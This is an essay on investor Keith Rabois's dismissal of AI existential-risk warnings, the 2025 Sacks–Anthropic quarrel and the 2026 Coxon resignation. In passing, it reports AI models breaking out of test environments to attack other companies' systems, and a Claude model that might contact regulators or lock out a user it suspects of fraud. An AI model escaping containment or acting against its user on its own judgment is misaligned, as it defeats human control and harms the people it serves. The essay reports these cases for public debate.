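# Keith Rabois on AI existential risk and "doomer" arguments

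## Who Keith Rabois is and what the dispute over AI doom is about

Keith Rabois is an American technology investor and a managing director at the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. He has dismissed the safety warnings that AI companies give about their own products, most plainly in an October 2025 post on X about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The warnings concern existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

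Rabois practised law for some years before moving into technology. He was an executive vice president at PayPal from 2000 to 2002, worked at LinkedIn from 2005 to 2007, and became chief operating officer of the payments company Square in 2010. In 2013 he left Square and joined Khosla Ventures, and a year later he co-founded Opendoor, which buys and sells houses. He moved to the venture firm Founders Fund in 2019 and returned to Khosla Ventures in January 2024. None of these jobs was in AI research. His long experience in judging companies and the people who run them is much more relevant to some parts of the dispute than to others.

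Rabois's firm, Khosla Ventures, has a financial stake in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is the main rival of Anthropic, the company he attacked. Khosla was the first venture capital firm to invest in OpenAI, in 2018, and in October 2024 it raised another $405 million to invest in it. This stake could explain some of his hostility to Anthropic, but it explains hostility to safety warnings in general less well, because OpenAI's own leaders now give them too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured slowing down, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

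The other interest is political. In October 2025, the Senate confirmed Rabois's husband, Jacob Helberg, as the Trump administration's under secretary of state for economic affairs, a post that deals with technology supply chains, among other things. This puts Rabois close to a government that has its own stake in the argument over AI rules, though it doesn't show what he thinks.

### The argument for existential risk

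The argument has four steps, and a critic needs to reject only one of them.

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly, because AI already does part of the work of building the next AI.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem.
3. A very capable system with the wrong goals could slip out of human control and do irreversible harm.
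4. Competition keeps the companies building anyway, so one company's restraint won't remove the danger.

The first step depends on recursive self-improvement, or RSI, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* describes as a hypothetical AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disputes the case for RSI. As he summarises it, progress is fast and depends heavily on AI tools that are already superhuman in areas such as mathematics, so AI will do more and more of the work on itself until it is superhuman in everything that matters. Lambert thinks this understates the human bottlenecks in building models and in deciding how an organisation spends its resources. He also expects AI to stay uneven, superb at some things and poor at others, and calls his alternative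 "lossy self-improvement". He concedes that the researchers who believe in RSI have forecast AI's abilities better than he has. That record counts in their favour, but it doesn't settle how much AI will gain from improving itself.

In a thread that Nolan quotes, Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that alignment researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

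In theory, a rogue AI system could evade oversight, replicate itself and resist shutdown, then develop biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Such loss of control used to be pure conjecture, but by the autumn of 2026 there were small real cases of the first steps. Newton recounts in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models had compromised at least three organisations.

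People disagree about what those cases prove. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the agents were trying to complete the task they had, using skills nobody knew they possessed, and were nowhere near being independent beings with plans of their own. A reader replied beneath the essay that this is little comfort, since any widely used system will sooner or later receive a badly specified or malicious instruction. I put more weight on the reply, because the third step requires a system that people can't stop, and it doesn't much matter whether that system is rebelling or just persisting with its task.

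Insiders cite the fourth step to explain why they stay. Marks says companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) calls this a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the risk but nobody believes they can stop alone.

### The camps and their names

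"Doomer" is a mostly mocking label for people who think AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify slowing or stopping AI development. Robison (2023) described doomers as one of Silicon Valley's factions in *existential risk of sentient AI killing us is ‘not worthy of conversation’*, an article about a remark by Vinod Khosla, the founder of Rabois's firm. *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) shows that by August 2025 the debate had also drawn in David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and, like Rabois, a former PayPal executive.

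Accelerationism is the opposing view, that AI should develop as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the online movement that turned this view into an ideology and a public identity. Many investors hold the view without joining the movement.

The name e/acc is a play on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of EA provides money and staff for work on AI risk, but much of the movement focuses on global poverty and animal welfare, and many people who worry about AI have no tie to it. Even so, critics of AI safety often use "EA" and "doomer" interchangeably.

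The labels also hide large differences in degree. Researchers use "p(doom)" to mean a person's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts the usual answers at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, says about 80%. Someone whose estimate is 10% may well keep working at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models. Lambert fits neither camp because he worries about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure but thinks extinction is too unlikely to discuss.

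### The Coxon resignation

Such warnings are years old. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, by Fortune's count (2026), signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The general public mostly paid no attention.

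That changed on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his account, OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff had but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views five days later.

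Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as paddo reports, and published a plan under which the company would keep building AI.

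People have read too much into Hubinger's number. It is his personal estimate, not a company forecast, and The Next Web rightly adds that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events are not measurements. It also concerns future systems. According to GDN Online, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how a later AI might kill everyone. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Hinton has no company to sell, but his support is also a subjective judgment rather than a measurement.

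Critics soon complained that Coxon had offered very little evidence they could check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, wanted emails, named projects and specific cases of leaders ignoring warning signs, and found none. That complaint is fair. Forlini also complained that Coxon didn't say what to do, which is only partly right. Coxon proposed no bill, but The Rundown AI reports that he called for a coordinated slowdown and said it might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill along those lines earlier that month, which would ban the development of superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI work.

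### Four ways to dismiss the warnings

People who dismiss warnings of AI doom often make quite different claims from one another. They may think that the risk is small, that the people warning of it are insincere, that the remedy is worse than the danger, or that other dangers matter more. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

Anyone who says the risk is small has to reject self-improvement, the difficulty of alignment or the loss of control. Lambert does this openly, and so does Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and now runs an AI company. But in a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, according to *AI Safety Is Not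 A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). These surveys can't show that the risk is real, but they make it hard to argue that only a fringe or one company is worried.

Alexander separates several versions of the charge of insincerity before arguing against them. One is that AI companies warn of doom to advertise their products, since an AI that could kill everyone would presumably also be able to handle a firm's paperwork. Another is that they want to draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is that they seek regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. If AI is considered too dangerous for most people to build, a few large firms get the market.

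Alexander's best evidence is that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Coxon also told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). These facts count heavily against the charge that somebody invented the fear to sell shares, but much less against the milder suspicion that a company with sincere fears also finds them useful. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a protest statement from the day before, whose more than 1,000 signatories took the company's warnings at face value and condemned it for carrying on despite them.

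Proof that insiders were insincere about the risk would remove their word as a reason to believe in it, but would not affect the four steps or show that the risk is small. The test of motives also applies to everyone, including Rabois, whose firm owns part of OpenAI, and Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic. Newton grants that the companies are flawed messengers but takes the warnings seriously anyway.

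A person can accept that AI might be dangerous and still think the remedy is worse. The blog essay *AI doomers will doom us* argues that an enforceable ban would need a police state to hunt for hidden chip factories and watch for large draws of electricity, and that this state would go on to suppress other technologies. Of the ways to dismiss AI doom arguments, this one is closest to accelerationism. It is weaker against milder remedies, such as a duty to publish safety tests, which needs no police state. It also depends on an estimate of the risk, even if unstated, because surveillance that would be absurd against a one-in-a-million danger is easier to justify if the chance is one in ten.

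The claim that other dangers matter more is about priorities, and people often combine it with one of the other claims. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), says that AI isn't intelligent and that present techniques won't make it so. He then calls worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He is making separate claims about the size of the risk, priorities and motives, and each needs its own evidence.

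## What Rabois has written about AI safety and the people who warn of danger

Rabois's clearest statement on AI safety is an October 2025 post on X that questions Anthropic's motives. "If Anthropic actually believed their rhetoric about safety," he wrote, "they can always shut down the company. And lobby then." Hamid quotes the post in *OpenAI aligns with Trump while Anthropic fights regulation*, after a much longer list of David Sacks's complaints about Anthropic at the time.

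In the post, Rabois neither estimates the risk nor says whether AI systems can be aligned. He has no known dated posts mocking doomers or effective altruists, or commenting on the 2026 warnings or on the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. That leaves only the eighteen-word post to interpret, and it makes most sense as part of a quarrel that broke out the week it appeared.

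### The quarrel over Jack Clark's essay

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, co-founded Anthropic and was its head of policy when he published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" on October 13, 2025. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he described himself in the essay as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature".

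Clark gave two reasons for the fear, and a critic could have disputed either one. The first was the alignment problem. He wrote that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and that they behave strangely when those goals don't match what people want. The second was recursive self-improvement. He could see the beginnings of a path by which AI systems would design their own successors.

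Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked the company's motives instead, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also mainly blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was hurting startups. Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and had endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers disclose how they handle safety.

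Sacks made two accusations that are in some tension. He accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which is a business motive, and of promoting "the Left's vision of AI regulation", which is a political one. The examples that Hamid lists are mostly political: Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" and backed Kamala Harris in 2024, and the company had hired former Biden officials. A company can have both motives, but executives who push for rules out of political conviction aren't simply faking a fear for profit, and none of these examples shows that the fear is fake.

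Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks denied that the government was targeting the company, noting that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across federal agencies.

Rabois then joined in. His version was narrower than Sacks's and didn't mention the Left or startups. It was also more drastic, because he invited Anthropic's owners to close a business that investors valued at $183 billion. CNBC's *As Anthropic tries to keep pace with OpenAI* put the value of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, at $500 billion. Rabois's own firm held a stake in OpenAI.

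The following Monday, Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and prominent Democratic donor, is a former PayPal executive like Sacks and Rabois. Sacks replied that the "real issue" was a plan to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states (Newsio, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, extended the attack to safety groups in general. Fortune (2025) quotes him on an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

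Amodei replied on Tuesday, October 21, with a long statement disputing what he called "inaccurate claims". According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025), he pointed out that Anthropic had praised some of Trump's executive orders on AI and that he had met the president in July. He also said that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. According to Crypto News Navigator, he said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic.

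The text of SB 53 supports Amodei on that last point. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which suggests the law was not meant to crush small competitors. But Amodei was responding to Sacks, and his statement does little to answer Rabois's challenge and may even strengthen it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's mission includes keeping America's lead in AI, and a reader of Clark's essay may wonder why a company frightened of AI wants to be ahead.

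The dispute continued in August 2026, when Amodei wrote another long post answering the investor Gavin Baker, who had discussed Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) countered that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't refute the charge of regulatory capture, because a rule can both make a product safer and protect the companies that already sell it.

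### Would a company that believed in the danger shut down?

Rabois didn't spell out an argument. The one his post implies is short:

1. If Anthropic believed that its technology might be catastrophic, it would shut down.
2. Anthropic has not shut down.
3. So Anthropic does not believe it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes the second premise. The argument therefore depends on whether believing in the danger would lead a company to close.

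Anthropic answers that other companies would build the technology anyway. If it closed, its customers would go to OpenAI or Google, many of its researchers would probably follow, and the frontier would have one fewer company that worries about safety. On this view, what Anthropic should do depends on whether the danger is larger with or without the company, rather than on how large the danger is.

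To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of human extinction is 10% if Anthropic closes, but 9% if it stays open, because of its safety research and its example to other companies. Then a company that sincerely fears AI should stay open, since cutting the risk by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. But if Anthropic's presence instead speeds up the race, leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises the chance to 12%, a company that knew this and cared about survival would close.

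Anthropic can't know which of these it is doing. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the helpful case. If it stays open, the risk is 9*q* + 12(1 − *q*) percent, which is below 10% only when *q* is greater than two-thirds. With these made-up figures, Anthropic has to be fairly confident that it does some good, rather than just think it probably does, because the harm in the bad case is twice the benefit in the good one.

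This kind of confidence is suspiciously convenient for people whose salaries and shares depend on the company staying open. Rabois is therefore partly right to be suspicious of Anthropic, though he suggested that it doesn't believe its own warnings. It is more plausible that its leaders sincerely believe the warnings but deceive themselves about how much good their own influence does.

The first premise has another weakness. People who believe AI is dangerous but expect it to cure diseases and end poverty might accept some extra risk to get those benefits sooner, even if others are appalled that nobody asked them.

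In the more useful half of the post, "And lobby then", Rabois seems to anticipate the reply that Anthropic needs to stay in business to influence the rules. If Anthropic shut down, it would have no product to protect, so nobody could accuse it of seeking an advantage over competitors. But it would also have much less to lobby with, because politicians listen to it partly for its money and first-hand knowledge of the newest models.

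People with nothing to sell also come under suspicion. Safety nonprofits already do roughly what Rabois recommends, yet Krishnan included them in his "industrial complex". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* recounts that in the same week as the quarrel over Clark, OpenAI's chief strategy officer explained why the company had sent subpoenas to some of these nonprofits, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

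### Evidence about sincerity

Anthropic keeps building AI while asking for rules that would bind every developer. A company that feared AI but couldn't stop its rivals might do that, and so might a company seeking regulatory capture. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic warned that without such a law, labs would have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is a sensible account of why voluntary caution weakens in a race, but a cynical lobbyist would write the same thing. Distinguishing the two motives requires evidence that would look different if the company were only pretending to be afraid.

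Some of it comes from *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, whose reporter heard Clark deliver his essay as a speech at an AI safety conference in Berkeley weeks before he published it. The reporter thought the speech was a genuine account of a technologist's doubts about his own products. That is only one listener's impression, and a good speaker can seem sincere. The article's stronger point is that a really sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't turn the federal government into an enemy. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) calls the talk of a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists".

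Jacob Coxon is a better witness, because he came close to passing Rabois's test. He couldn't shut Anthropic down, but he gave up his job and publicly called for a slowdown. If only people who leave deserve belief, Coxon deserves it, and his resignation note contradicts Rabois's conclusion about those who stayed. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, quotes the note at the start of a long and hostile history of the community where much of the worry about AI began. Duncan describes a movement that bred "salvation stories", and asks why the public should trust its alumni. His suspicion differs from Rabois's, because people inside such a movement could be sincere and still be wrong.

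Alexander makes the broadest case against the corporate-motive story in an essay of October 2026. If companies had invented the fear, it should be weaker among experts who have nothing to gain from it. Alexander's main evidence that it isn't weaker is Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey, in which more than half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more. The respondents had all presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Among them, 72% also said AI safety research should have a higher priority. They answered long before Coxon resigned, so the publicity around him can't have influenced them. Alexander expects the numbers would be higher today, which is likely but only a guess.

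The survey has limits. Skill at building AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting its effects, and some academics hope for jobs or grants from the same companies. Wanting more safety research also doesn't mean wanting to stop AI development. But the survey does show that the fear is common among people whom Anthropic doesn't pay, which is enough to answer the charge that the fear is a corporate product.

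Alexander also argues that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb", but this is less convincing. Anthropic's warnings certainly hurt it politically without ruining it, and investors bought enormous quantities of its shares a year later. A cynic could reply that the plot worked. The cynic would have a much harder time explaining the opinions of outside researchers and Amodei's record of worrying about superintelligence years before he had a company.

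Some people who fear AI have almost the opposite complaint to Sacks's. They think Anthropic lobbies too timidly, and they recall that it won a softer version of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, but never quite endorsed it. That looks more like a company whose commercial interests have tempered its fears than one that invented them to get regulation.

### If Anthropic were bluffing

Even if leaked emails proved Rabois right and showed that Anthropic's leaders privately thought the danger was nonsense, the survey and the incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments would still be evidence, because neither depends on what Amodei believes.

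The emails might even be bad news. Anthropic justifies staying open by saying it is more careful than its rivals, but a company that secretly thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to take care. In the invented example, that would undermine the hope that Anthropic's presence lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, while its presence could still speed up the race. Proof of insincerity would therefore damage Anthropic's case for staying open far more than it would damage the case for existential risk.

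### The same demand from people who fear AI

Like Rabois, Yoshua Bengio thinks that people who believe in the danger should stop. In October 2026 he published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed it to employees rather than companies, but it depends on a similar premise, that people who take the danger seriously shouldn't be building the most capable models.

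Rabois and Bengio draw different conclusions from that premise. Rabois infers from the fact that Anthropic hasn't stopped that it doesn't believe in the danger, while Bengio starts from the belief, which he shares, and concludes that people should leave. Anyone who accepts the premise has to choose between these conclusions, and the evidence that the fear is sincere favours Bengio's.

Bengio's appeal, like Rabois's post, has to be judged by its likely effects. A safety researcher's departure might make a lab more reckless, or a less worried person might take the job. But a single resignation is a much smaller step than closing a company, and if many safety-minded people left together, the lab would lose skills and credibility it couldn't easily replace. Coxon's departure also did more to publicize the danger than years of careful statements from people who stayed.

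In September 2026 Sacks, who had by then left the White House post, advised the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. This is a milder demand than Rabois's and a fairer test of motives, because a company that slows down can speed up again if its rivals take advantage, while one that closes cannot. And if a lab asks for no favours, nobody can accuse it of warning of disaster to get them. But a lab that slows down alone loses ground, and what it would most need in return is a rule that makes its rivals slow down too.

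## What Rabois's forecasts, investments and policy demands show

Two years before Rabois suggested that Anthropic close, he doubted that it would become a significant business. In September 2023 he claimed on X that nobody had founded a great startup in San Francisco since March 2020. Sheel Mohnot, another venture capitalist, offered to bet $100,000, payable to charity, on a $5 billion valuation within ten years. Rabois answered that he was "highly skeptical" about Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021. There is no public evidence that he accepted the bet.

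He would have lost it quickly. In April 2026, when the bet still had more than seven years to run, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* put Anthropic's possible stock market value near $800 billion, 160 times Mohnot's figure. A private valuation can mislead, since it is only the price a few investors agree on for a small slice of a company. But Axios also reported that Anthropic's revenue had tripled that year to $30 billion, six times the valuation in Mohnot's bet.

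The remark may have had more to do with San Francisco than with AI. Rabois had moved to Miami in 2020, where he co-founded the company OpenStore and backed other local startups (Fortune, 2024), so he had a personal interest in the idea that San Francisco was finished.

Rabois's forecast was about money, and a company's value doesn't show whether it is dangerous. His mistake is still somewhat relevant to the argument about risk, because Anthropic became valuable by making models that were much better at work people pay for, above all programming. The case for existential risk starts with a forecast that AI's abilities will keep growing fast, and anyone who underrated that growth in 2023 should now be a little less confident that it will stop. But Rabois gave no reasons for his scepticism, and he may just have thought that Anthropic would lose to OpenAI.

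### What he said about AI safety in May 2025

Rabois went further on TBPN, a daily technology talk show, than in his post about Anthropic. On May 22, 2025, a host asked him how people would look back on the AI safety era of 2023 and 2024. "Well, it's DOA," he replied, according to the show's transcript (TBPN, 2025), and he suggested that nobody with credibility talked about it anymore. He said that the debate about AI taking over was finished in the United States "for a very long time" and that the priorities now were to accelerate AI and make sure Western AI dominated the Chinese Communist Party's. He called AI safety a "canard" and added, "It wasn't a serious concern."

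Rabois also called AI safety a euphemism. In the transcript, he says it really means "anti attack", which is almost certainly a mishearing of "anti-tech". A summary of the same interview, TBPN Digest's *Keith Rabois on founder mode, Airbnb's pivot, AI consolidation* (2025), changes this to "anti-acceleration rhetoric", which makes him sound closer to the accelerationist movement than his own words do.

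Rabois pronounced the debate dead for a very long time. This was a fair description of Washington politics that spring. A few months later, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) also described a dramatic shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". But Rabois's statement did badly as a forecast, because Coxon's resignation revived the debate sixteen months after he made it.

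The other claim, that the danger "wasn't a serious concern", is the closest Rabois is known to have come to saying that the risk is small. He gave no argument for it. The mood in Washington doesn't support it either, because politicians can lose interest in a risk without the risk getting smaller.

Rabois described the idea he was rejecting as "a sentient AI that's gonna take over" and that nobody can unplug. Worried researchers make a somewhat different argument, which requires a very capable system with the wrong goal. Such a system might not be sentient. Unplugging is a better objection, but it works only if people notice the problem in time and control every machine the system is running on. The OpenAI models that got out of a test environment in 2026 had reached another company's systems. People could still stop them, so the episode doesn't refute Rabois, but it makes unplugging look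 less reliable as a safeguard.

One of the hosts had given him a harder case right after the "DOA" remark. An Anthropic researcher had written that day that if Claude Opus thought a user was faking data in a drug trial, it might contact the press or regulators, or lock the user out of the computer. Rabois agreed that this was scary and said it seemed "pretty stupid", but he didn't think it was what most people meant by AI safety. It is fairly close to what alignment researchers mean, because a model that acts against its user based on its own judgment of right and wrong is a small example of a system whose goals differ from its user's.

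Rabois took some other problems seriously. He thought that models could be biased, and that the people who control them could use them to manipulate the public, as he believed could happen with TikTok. He also admired startups working on "observability", or finding out why a model did what it did, and compared their work to brain surgery. Safety researchers do much the same work, as the host had just pointed out. So Rabois accepts that a model can be dangerous if the wrong people control it, but dismisses the possibility that nobody will be able to control it.

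### AI as a business

By the time of that interview, six of his last eleven investments were in AI companies, up from "literally zero" before the previous year. On the same show in December 2025, in *Live @ NYSE with Keith Rabois, Emily Sundberg, Adam Faze* (2025), he said AI companies made up between two-thirds and three-quarters of his investments over the past 18 months. He told the journalist Eric Newcomer, in *Keith Rabois and Eric Newcomer's Heated Conversation on Tech, Trump, and Tariffs* (2026), that he looked at what a product was worth to a customer and whether the company could keep providing that value as the big labs improved their models, rather than seeking out AI companies as such.

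Most of these companies are at what investors call the application layer, which means they build products for a particular job on top of models that somebody else has trained. Rabois said in December that he expected such companies to have "extremely positive gross margins", meaning that customers must pay well over the direct cost of serving them, much of which comes from running the models. TBPN Digest's *Keith Rabois* (2025) gives his example of a $5 million contract that costs $10 million to deliver, which he didn't regard as a business. He made an exception for companies that build frontier models, hardware or infrastructure, because they lose money on purpose.

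He applies this in legal software, where he backed Spellbook, which sells to companies' own legal departments, and was sceptical of Harvey, which sells to large law firms. In-house lawyers want to spend less, whereas a firm that bills by the hour may not want its lawyers to work faster. According to a profile published with the *Live @ NYSE* transcript, he also warned in April 2026 that general-purpose models might improve faster than specialised products, and that many recent investments in application companies were "not going to look so hot".

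That warning is relevant to existential risk because it means Rabois takes rapid progress in AI seriously enough to worry about what it will do to companies like the ones he buys. He treats this progress as a threat to their profits, and he hasn't said how far he expects it to go.

Rabois's comments on OpenAI show the same habit of mind. He thought in December that ChatGPT could do extremely well if the company focused on it and didn't get "distracted as being a pure research lab". TBPN Digest reports that he was worried specifically about research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The transcript is less clear, because it runs the speakers together at that point and the words "AGI blah blah" may belong to a host. Either way, Rabois was worried about management's time. For people who fear AI, whether OpenAI succeeds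 in building AGI is nearly all that matters, and they would welcome a decision to give it up and sell a better chatbot.

Rabois was similarly relaxed about work. He expected "job substitution" but no job elimination, because data centers would need plumbers and electricians even if AI did some of the work of accountants and lawyers. People usually say this about powerful but ordinary technologies, and Rabois seems to think of AI as unusually good business software.

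His investments are weaker evidence for that reading than his words are, though. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could still buy shares in Spellbook, since a tool for drafting contracts does very little to bring superintelligence closer. Investing in a frontier lab would be stronger evidence, but Khosla Ventures first invested in OpenAI years before Rabois returned to the firm.

### American money and Chinese AI

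Rabois has at times treated AI as something much more dangerous than business software. In April 2023, while he was still at Founders Fund, the news site The Information reported that American institutions were investing in Chinese venture firms, which were funding Chinese rivals to OpenAI. "This needs to be illegal," he wrote on X. Mollman (2023), in *American investors shouldn't be 'arming the enemy'*, reports that when another user objected that the venture firms were technically Chinese, Rabois replied that in that case they shouldn't be allowed to take American money from limited partners, the pension funds, endowments and other investors that supply a venture fund's capital. The Biden administration was reportedly considering an order to restrict such investment, and Rabois wanted it to "move on it already".

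He appears to have kept this view. According to the profile published with the *Live @ NYSE* transcript, in April 2026 he called export controls on advanced chips "a good thing for the United States national security" and criticised an opponent of the controls as "self-interested".

Rabois can consistently call AI a weapon in Chinese hands and dismiss the fear that it will escape everyone's control, because a weapon can be dangerous because of who holds it. But his position on China shows that he doesn't object on principle to governments restraining AI, so such an objection can't explain his disagreement with doomers. He wants the government to restrain AI by law where he believes the danger is real, even at some cost to American investors and chipmakers. If he came to believe that loss of control was a real danger, he would have no obvious reason to reject restraint at home. Control over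 advanced chips is also one of the main tools that governments would need to enforce an international slowdown.

The suspicion of self-interest that Sacks raised about Anthropic could apply to Rabois too. One of the firms in The Information's report was the Chinese affiliate of Sequoia, a competitor of Founders Fund, and a ban would have hurt it. Rabois may still be sincere, just as Anthropic's fears may be real even if it could gain from regulation.

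### How far he is an accelerationist

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known accelerationist essay by an investor, "Why AI Will Save the World", in June 2023. It is nearly 7,000 words long. Rabois's known remarks on AI safety would fit on a page, so any comparison of the two men's views is between a detailed doctrine and a few opinions.

Andreessen and Rabois both want faster AI development, but for different reasons. Andreessen called for much larger and faster development, as Gordon (2023) reported in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.'*, and Rabois named acceleration as a priority. Andreessen thinks that more intelligence makes almost everything better, from science to education, and would presumably want AI quickly even if no other country were building it. Rabois gave the need to beat China as his reason. That is a reason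 for one country not to slow down alone, but a much weaker argument against a slowdown that China also joined.

Unlike Rabois, Andreessen also gives an argument that the danger isn't real. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely than a toaster to become sentient. This argument has the same weakness as Rabois's remark about sentient AI. Current models, unlike toasters, can write software, use the internet and look for ways around obstacles, whether or not they are conscious.

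Rabois's position on regulation is less clear, and he has no known general theory of how much AI needs. a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) summarises Andreessen's view as wanting open markets, rather than regulation, to shape AI's future. Rabois leans the same way on biased models, saying in May 2025 that "maybe the market sorts that out". But in the same interview he called the legal obligations that all companies have "real and serious".

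His demand for investment controls is the clearest departure from a general hostility to regulation, because the state would tell private investors where they may not put their money. It conflicts much less with Andreessen's essay than with free-market slogans, since both men want a strong state when dealing with China. Andreessen, too, treats Chinese dominance as the greatest danger and wants American government and industry to work together to prevent it. Rabois's position is a kind of national accelerationism, in which America speeds up and its government tries to slow China down. Someone who believed that faster AI was good for humanity wherever it happened would find it hard to accept the attempt to slow China.

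Rabois and Andreessen sound most alike when they talk about their critics. Andreessen dismissed the fears about AI as an "irrational" moral panic. He also spoke of a "hysterical freakout" in Washington, in an interview that Shin (2023) covered in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. But in his essay he acknowledges that some people who warn of danger are true believers, and he distinguishes them from those who hope to profit from regulation. Rabois makes less allowance for sincere fear, both when he talks of a canard and a euphemism and in his October 2025 post about Anthropic.

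Rabois is not known to have called himself e/acc. Andreessen has done so publicly, posting "E/acc!" during the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, as Lichtenberg (2023) recounts in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. The article also mentions Sacks, who argued that Altman should get his job back, but not Rabois. His absence from one article proves little, but Rabois posts freely and has had plenty of chances to adopt the label.

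Rabois's position can't be inferred from his friends' views either. Reid Hoffman, from the same PayPal circle, also calls himself a techno-optimist, but he rejected Andreessen's later manifesto on technology. According to Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*, he called it "kind of dumb" to think that major technologies couldn't have negative side effects, and noted that all his AI projects had safety teams. Rabois told Eric Newcomer in 2026 that Hoffman had "the wrong views on many topics".

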